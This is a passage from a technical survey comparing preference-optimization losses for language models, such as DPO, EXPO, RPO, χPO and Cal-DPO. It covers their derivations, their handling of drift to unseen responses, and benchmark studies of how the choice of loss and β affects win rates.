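This loss, first called TYPO, reappears in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) as one of two losses named EXPO. If the reference policy already matches the raters' preferences, it minimizes both terms, so training leaves it unchanged for every λ. With two responses, the minimizing policy gives A a probability of (p + λ·π_ref(A))/(1 + λ).

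The table shows the resulting probability of A when 80% of raters prefer it.

| Loss | Reference gives A 0.5 | Reference gives A 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| DPO, β = 10 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| EXPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| EXPO, λ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| EXPO, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column confirms the objection, but the objection applies to the KL-regularized objective rather than to DPO's change of variables. Optimizing that objective exactly also gives 0.94, because it treats the reference as a prior and the reward as new evidence. If the reference already reflects the raters' views, those views are counted twice. The only exception is a prompt on which raters are evenly split, where DPO also keeps the reference.

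The second criterion is interpolation. As β approaches zero, DPO and IPO move towards always giving the best response, while EXPO moves towards matching the raters' proportions as λ approaches zero. Hu and colleagues accept that the better limit depends on the application. In this example, a policy that matches the raters gives the less popular answer 20% of the time, which is useful for variety but not for a question with one correct answer.

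Matching the raters' preferences is also a strange goal when applied to all possible text. If the policy matches them on every pair, each response's probability is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and no reference policy favours fluent language. If there were 2.5 billion poor two-token strings, a good response with a reward 10 higher than theirs would have a probability below 0.001%. The criterion makes sense only among a few plausible candidates, and EXPO relies on its second term to keep the policy near them.

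A third criterion concerns constraints on training, such as early stopping and weight decay. Under these constraints, DPO and RLHF no longer have the same solution. In a small simulation, Hu and colleagues added the same quadratic penalty to both objectives, and the two solutions moved further apart as the penalty's weight increased. EXPO's derivation does not rely on DPO and RLHF having the same solution, so these constraints do not undermine it.

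The second EXPO loss regresses the policy's preference probability on a weighted average:

(σ(Δ) − [λ·σ(Δ_ref) + (1 − λ)])².

Averaged over raters, its target is λ·σ(Δ_ref) + (1 − λ)·p, so it also preserves a reference that already matches the raters. But it depends only on ratios within pairs and does not limit unseen responses.

In simulations with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO came close to those values at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO converged to always giving the first response. Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and on film reviews. With GPT-4 as the judge, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

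### A supervised term on preferred responses

The cheapest addition raises the probability of the preferred responses, which the DPO loss has already computed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO):

L_DPO − η·E_{y∼ν}[log π(y)].

The baseline distribution ν can be the preferred responses or samples from the initial model. The added term is EXPO's penalty when ν consists of samples from the reference policy. Other methods had already added supervised terms to preference losses, and RPO's contribution is a theory of why these terms help.

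The theory starts from a pessimistic version of RLHF. An adversary chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline, and the policy has to do well against that choice. Write L(r) for the reward-fitting loss and c for the adversary's weight. The problem is

max over π, min over r: L(r) + c·(E_π[r] − E_ν[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)).

Liu and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. The best policy for a fixed reward has a net value of β·log Z, so the adversary minimizes

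L(r) + c·(β·log Z − E_ν[r]).

Substituting r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z, as in the DPO derivation, turns the first term into the DPO loss and cancels log Z from the second. Up to a constant, the second term is then −cβ·E_ν[log π(y)], which is the supervised term with η = cβ. The adversary avoids rewards that overrate an unseen response because they increase Z, and the supervised term has the same effect on the policy.

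The added term gives a guarantee that DPO lacks. The learned policy's true reward falls short of any competing policy's by at most a constant times C²/√N, where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how well the data cover the competing policy. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy rather than every policy. The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the optimization problem is solved exactly.

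Liu and colleagues also point out that β only scales DPO's gradient on each pair, while the supervised term changes its direction. In the earlier notation for displacement, let w = β·σ(−βρ) be the pair's weight, and take the preferred response as the target. A small step now lowers the preferred response's probability only if

g_w·g_l > (1 + η/w)·‖g_w‖².

As the margin grows, w shrinks and the supervised term gains influence. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", g_w·g_l is initially about 7.7 times ‖g_w‖², so at β = 0.1, η must exceed 0.33 to stop "No" from losing probability. That model has only one parameter, so preventing this loss also stops the margin from growing. A real network has many more parameters, but the two terms can still conflict.

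A supervised term also conflicts with DPO when the best response is missing from the data. In Song and colleagues' example with linear features, DPO correctly moved probability from both compared responses to a better one that nobody had rated. A supervised term would have pulled the policy back towards the preferred response.

Liu and colleagues trained models with the data and settings of two public 7-billion-parameter chat models. They report that RPO reduced the fall in the preferred responses' probabilities and beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. But in the RSO experiments, adding a supervised term to the hinge loss gave no significant gain, so the benefit may depend on the loss and the task.

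### A stronger penalty on large ratios

Song and colleagues conjecture that even RLHF's KL penalty is too weak for a guarantee under single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. A policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference and still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) address this weakness in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. With u = π(y)/π_ref(y), the convex function that defines the combined penalty is

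h(u) = u·log u + ½(u − 1)².

Its derivative is log u + u, which χPO substitutes for log u in the DPO loss. The original loss also clips the resulting margin. When a response has become much less likely, u is tiny and the log-ratio dominates, as in DPO. But u dominates for responses that have become much more likely, so the ratio can grow only about linearly with the reward.

Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1.386 higher than every other response. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies its weight by about a million and gives it half of all the probability. The χPO optimum multiplies its probability by only about 12. The smaller increase helps if the high reward is an error, but it also slows the policy's move towards a rare response that really is better.

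χPO needs no extra samples and has a guarantee under single-policy coverage. Its loss still depends only on the compared responses, though. If A and B both become 99 times less likely and C takes their probability, the loss on a comparison of A with B does not change. On a comparison of C with A, the margin would be 108 instead of DPO's 9.2, so χPO discourages the drift more strongly than DPO if the data contain such a comparison.

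### Fitting reward values

A reward model can supply information that single labels lack. Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation minimizes the squared error described earlier between reward gaps and scaled margins, with a learned reward in place of the true one. Every pair then has a finite target. The pairs need no labels, so the method can use any responses the reward model can score. However, the policy also learns the reward model's errors.

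To limit that problem, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses a set of plausible reward models. Among the policies that are optimal for one of these models, it selects the one with the smallest KL(π_ref‖π). The algebra is the same as for RPO with the reference as the baseline. Unlike the basic version, which constrains only margins, the pessimistic version also penalizes the loss of probability on reference samples.

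Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, fix the reward values without a reward model. They add two squared errors to a DPO-style loss:

(ℓ(y_w) − 1/(2β))² + (ℓ(y_l) + 1/(2β))²,

where ℓ is the log-ratio. IPO sets a target only for the difference between the two log-ratios, whereas Cal-DPO sets a target for each one. The preferred response therefore cannot fall along with the rejected one without increasing the loss. But every pair has the same targets, however strongly raters prefer the winner.

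### Pessimism from calibrated uncertainty

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the target depend on how predictable the preference is. It trains a pilot policy with DPO on some of the labelled data and tests the policy's predictions on the rest. It then applies conformal prediction, a method for giving predictions a known error rate, to the test results to set a cut-off for plausible outcomes. With a cut-off of 0.3, a pair has one plausible winner if the pilot policy gives the two responses 80% and 20% chances of winning, and two if it gives them 60% and 40%.

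The final policy trains on separate pairs that need no labels. For each one, it minimizes the worst expected loss over all reward gaps compatible with the plausible outcomes. If there is one plausible winner and ρ is its margin, the loss is

−log σ(βρ) + ε·max(0, βρ), with ε = γ/α.

Here γ is the error rate allowed for the predicted winner, and α is the error rate allowed for the reward gap. The loss equals the label-smoothed DPO loss for positive margins, with the same target when ε is below 1/2, and the ordinary DPO loss for negative margins. If both outcomes are plausible, the target is zero.

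Liu and colleagues prove that the uncertainty sets can cause an error that remains no matter how many unlabelled pairs the policy trains on. In their simulations, the policy's shortfall levelled off above zero. Their main experiments used rankings of six responses with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, which makes ε two-thirds. At those settings, the pairwise loss would have a target of zero for every pair, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

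The gains on a real dataset were small. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller than DPO's at the same requested coverage, and the policy predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. These figures measure how well the policy's implicit reward predicts rankings, not the quality of the text the policy writes.

### Which terms limit drift to unseen responses

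In the earlier example, the probability of the unseen response C rises from 0.01 to 0.99 without changing the DPO or IPO loss. This rise changes these methods' added or modified terms by different amounts, which the table shows before any weight such as λ is applied.

| Method | Change in the term | What it needs besides labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HyPO | +4.5 | Samples from the policy during training |
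| EXPO with a KL term | +4.5 | Samples from the reference |
| RPO on preferred responses | +4.6 | Nothing |
| Cal-DPO | +42 | Nothing |
| EXPO by regression | 0 | Nothing |
| χPO | 0 | Nothing |
| Reward distillation, basic version | 0 | A reward model |
| LatentCP-DPO | 0 | Unlabelled pairs |

RPO and Cal-DPO use only observed responses, but they still discourage the drift because they keep the probabilities of A and B up, and C can gain probability only from A and B. But in a language model, the observed responses have a negligible share of the total probability, so a policy could leave their probabilities unchanged and still change most of its output. Whether these terms constrain the policy then depends on how the network generalizes from the observed responses to others.

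Samples from the reference cover more text, but they can also miss a new fault in the policy. The earlier comparison with cross-entropy showed that a KL penalty on the policy's own samples increases far more when the policy starts to produce nonsense. Of the methods in the table, only HyPO applies that penalty, and it is also the only one that requires the model to generate text throughout training.

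## Whether the choice of loss changes results

If losses differ mainly in how far they move the policy at a given β, adjusting β should remove most of the difference between them. In that case, a benchmark score at a single β is little evidence about the loss itself. An experiment that tests whether the loss matters has to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of its settings.

### What a fair comparison needs

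β has no common scale across losses. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) tuned DPO and SimPO separately on Llama-3-8B by random search, and the best β was 0.01 for DPO and 1 for SimPO. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so its margins are much smaller and need a larger multiplier.

Two experimental designs can compare losses fairly. One trains each loss at many values of β and compares win rates at equal KL divergence from the reference, which shows how much each loss improves the win rate for a given divergence. The other tunes β for each loss and compares the best results, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. In the second design, each loss should get the same number of tuning runs, because the best of eleven noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of six.

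Using the same β for both losses is a weaker control. Yuan and colleagues call one of their comparisons between DPO and their modified loss, HyPO, fair because both used the same hyperparameters, including a β of 0.01 from an existing DPO recipe. But HyPO drops the reference margin on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, so at the same β it pushes the policy's margin further on those pairs. A smaller β might have given DPO some of the same benefit.

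KL divergence can keep growing as training continues, even at a fixed β, as it did in Kruzhilov's experiments. Comparing only final checkpoints can therefore favour a loss that changes the policy slowly over one whose best checkpoint came earlier.

Supervised terms can also distort a ranking of losses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* using ORPO, which replaces the log-ratio with a response's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), and has no reference policy. ORPO normally adds a supervised term and trains a base model in one stage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. When they moved the supervised training into a separate first stage, ORPO scored 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Most of ORPO's apparent deficit came from the training procedure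 rather than from how it compares responses.

### Win rate and KL divergence on summarization

Tang and colleagues compared the six GPO losses in a synthetic setting modelled on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). There, a fixed "gold-standard" reward model labelled the data for a second reward model, in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues then tracked the gold score as they optimized a policy against the second model. Optimizing too far can lower the gold score, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

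Tang and colleagues' losses train the policy directly, so there was no second reward model. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel a summarization dataset, then trained smaller T5 policies on the new labels with each loss and a range of β values. They then used the same preference model to compare the policies' summaries with those of a fixed policy trained by online IPO. They evaluated each run every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000.

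The paper gives the policies' size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. The smaller figure is probably a mistake, because the paper calls the model "Large" and the standard Large T5 has about 770 million. The paper also gives the training length as both 20,000 and 200,000 steps.

With every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The judge had also produced the training labels, so the fall can't come from a disagreement between the judge and the labels. More likely, the policies moved to responses that the labelled pairs contained little information about.

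The six curves nearly coincided, peaking at similar win rates and KL divergences. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed small differences. The prompts also came from the training set.

However, the losses peaked at different values of β. The table lists these values and the KL divergence at large β, alongside the two properties that should predict them: the relative strength κ at the reference policy and the behaviour of the loss at large margins.

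| Loss | κ | Push on a pair beyond βρ = 1 | Best β | KL at large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | Reverses | about 1 | Lowest |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | Stops | about 1 | Lowest |
| Hinge | 0 | Stops | about 10 | Middle |
| Exponential | 1 | Continues | about 10 | Highest |
| Logistic (DPO), Savage | 1/2 | Continues | about 10 | Highest |

As the KL divergences showed earlier, κ alone is a poor predictor. The best β for the exponential loss also matches the best β for the logistic loss, which has a similar tail, and not the best β for the squared loss. The tail matters even at large β because a small margin is then enough to reach it. At β = 10, for example, a margin of 0.1 gives βρ = 1. But the tail doesn't explain everything. The hinge loss becomes flat at the same point as the truncated quadratic loss, yet it allowed more KL divergence, possibly because its gradient doesn't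 shrink before that point.

The tenfold gap in the best β is less certain than the order of the KL divergences. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and colleagues say DPO performs best overall at a β of about 1, as does the squared loss. The two statements are based on different summaries of performance, and the sweep seems to have been coarse. The ratio between DPO's β and IPO's predicted from the target margins was only 2 to 4.7 for agreement of up to 99%.

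They also trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 to compare 2,000 summaries from each policy with the fine-tuned model's. Nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and performance dropped quickly when β was too large. The losses again had similar peak performance, and they were roughly equal when compared directly at β = 0.1. The best β therefore shifted about as much between the two experiments as it had between losses in the first.

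### Overoptimization within one epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study of the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and the reference-normalized hinge at seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out prompts. None of the losses had a supervised term, and every run lasted one epoch, with four intermediate checkpoints.

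As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. At small β, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best a quarter of the way through the epoch, then got worse as KL divergence kept growing. Comparing final checkpoints at small β would therefore have measured mostly how much each loss had degraded the model after its peak.

To describe the curves, they borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref) and fitted constants a and b, it is

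R(d) = d·(a − b·log d).

The score peaks at log d = a/b − 1. The formula gives 85% of the peak score at a quarter of the best KL divergence, and 61% at four times the best KL divergence. Overshooting by a given factor therefore lowers the score more than stopping short by the same factor.

The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the data don't favor it over a quadratic in d, which fitted about as well. As printed, the formula also can't be accurate near the reference, because it equals zero at d = 0, while a fine-tuned model wins some comparisons before preference training.

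DPO and the hinge loss performed similarly. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β and seemed less prone to overoptimization, and with the largest model its win rate hardly declined. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to the argument that DPO does not enforce its KL constraint effectively. IPO's lower KL is expected from its target margins, but a larger β would also have reduced DPO's. IPO may have avoided the decline only because its runs did not move far enough from the reference model to reach it. We could conclude that IPO makes better use of that movement only if it had a higher win rate than DPO at the same KL divergence.

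Model size had a clear effect. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference at the same β, performed worse and began to overoptimize almost immediately. DPO and the hinge loss also showed the same rise and fall with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic-HH, so the pattern is not specific to Pythia or to summarization.

For DPO and the hinge loss, neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy (the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly) had much relation to the win rate. For IPO, ranking accuracy had a weak positive relation to the win rate, but this disappeared within each model size. A comparison of losses therefore has to evaluate generated text rather than rely on validation accuracy.

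The win rate also rose and then fell as likelihood displacement, the drop in the preferred responses' log-probability, increased. In a separate toy problem with a single labelled pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though the results varied a lot between runs.

### Eight losses with tuned settings

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues study eight losses and several models. For chat, they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, then trained them for one epoch on UltraFeedback preferences. They tuned each loss over at least six values of β and usually several learning rates.

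They divide the losses into pairwise ones, which depend only on the difference between two scores, and pointwise ones, which also push each response's score up or down separately. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, minimizes −σ(βℓ(y_w)) + σ(βℓ(y_l)), where ℓ is the log-ratio. ASFT is the pointwise counterpart of ORPO. The table gives percentage win rates, as judged by GPT models.

| Loss | Type | TL;DR, 3B Llama | Arena-Hard, 8B Llama |
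|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, the win rates of seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of each other, about the spread chance would produce with 500 test prompts. ASFT is the exception, but its result depended on β. Its win rate was about 43 points lower in its original form, which amounts to β = 1.

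On chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the four pairwise and four pointwise losses were ranked at random, the probability of this split would be 1/70, or 0.014. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, but not clearly with the 3-billion-parameter model. The differences among the pairwise losses on Arena-Hard are close to the uncertainty in each score, which is about 2 points.

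This result is evidence against some of the terms added to limit drift to unseen responses. Cal-DPO and NCA both penalize a fall in the preferred response's probability, yet both scored below DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use model capacity to shift all of a prompt's scores together, which leaves less for ranking difficult pairs. They add that this matters only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, which would explain where the gap appears. They support this with a toy experiment, but they assigned the language tasks to difficulty levels after seeing where the losses differed.

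The tuned values of β allow another check on the theory. Gorbatovski and colleagues write IPO's target as 1/(2β), so their values need doubling to match the form (βρ − 1)² used here.

| Best β | Llama 3B, TL;DR | Llama 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Mistral 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| IPO, converted | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

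DPO needed the larger β every time, by factors roughly within the predicted range of 2 to 4.7. All these values are below DPO's common default of 0.1, so a study that kept the default would have understated DPO's performance.

The very small β values used for chat may help explain why tuned losses perform alike. At β = 0.002, IPO's target margin is 500, so a pair that reaches a margin of 100 still receives 80% of its initial push. Under DPO at β = 0.003, the same pair receives 85% of its initial push. Both losses are almost straight lines over that range, so the differences in their tails have little effect. The length of training and the learning rate then account for much of the limit on the policy's movement.

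The tuning was somewhat uneven. On Mistral, ORPO was tried with eleven values of β and DPO with six, and SimPO's margin was also tuned. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses probably isn't due to lucky runs, because on the 8-billion-parameter model it remained when each loss's three best configurations were averaged. The order within the pairwise group is less certain. On Mistral, IPO led SimPO by 24.5% to 23.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but SimPO led by 22.3% to 15.9% on Arena-Hard.

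### Rankings at a shared β

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares the most losses. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, on preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. No alternative was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple tests, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 point and that developers can safely use DPO.

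The data do not support a figure that small. DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If another loss varies as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points with five runs each, so a real advantage of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's.

A software bug also kept the training data in the same order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 loss functions had identical final training losses in all five runs. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap of about eight standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

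Even that gap may reflect regularization. DPO and IPO both used β = 0.1, but they define β differently, so IPO's initial regularization was four times as strong as DPO's. SimPO used β = 0.1 and a margin setting of 0.5, which keeps its gradient weight above half the maximum until the preferred response's tokens are, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. With the best settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that threshold is 1.6 times.

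With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and IPO 81.4%. Li attributes the reversal to scale. But the same untuned settings can work on one model and fail on another, and the scores partly measure answer format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict formatting rules and 62.9% under lenient ones.

Li's results outside the training task are easier to interpret. Five methods, including plain fine-tuning and a reinforcement learning method, differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH problems, so the differences between methods mostly did not carry over.

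EXO had a large lead over DPO on summaries, but that comparison also has the problem of using the same β for both losses. EXO's result on film reviews is stronger evidence that the choice of loss can matter, because it was measured at equal KL divergence. Still, that experiment covered only one small model and one task, and EXO is not among the convex losses whose curves nearly coincided in the study by Tang and colleagues.
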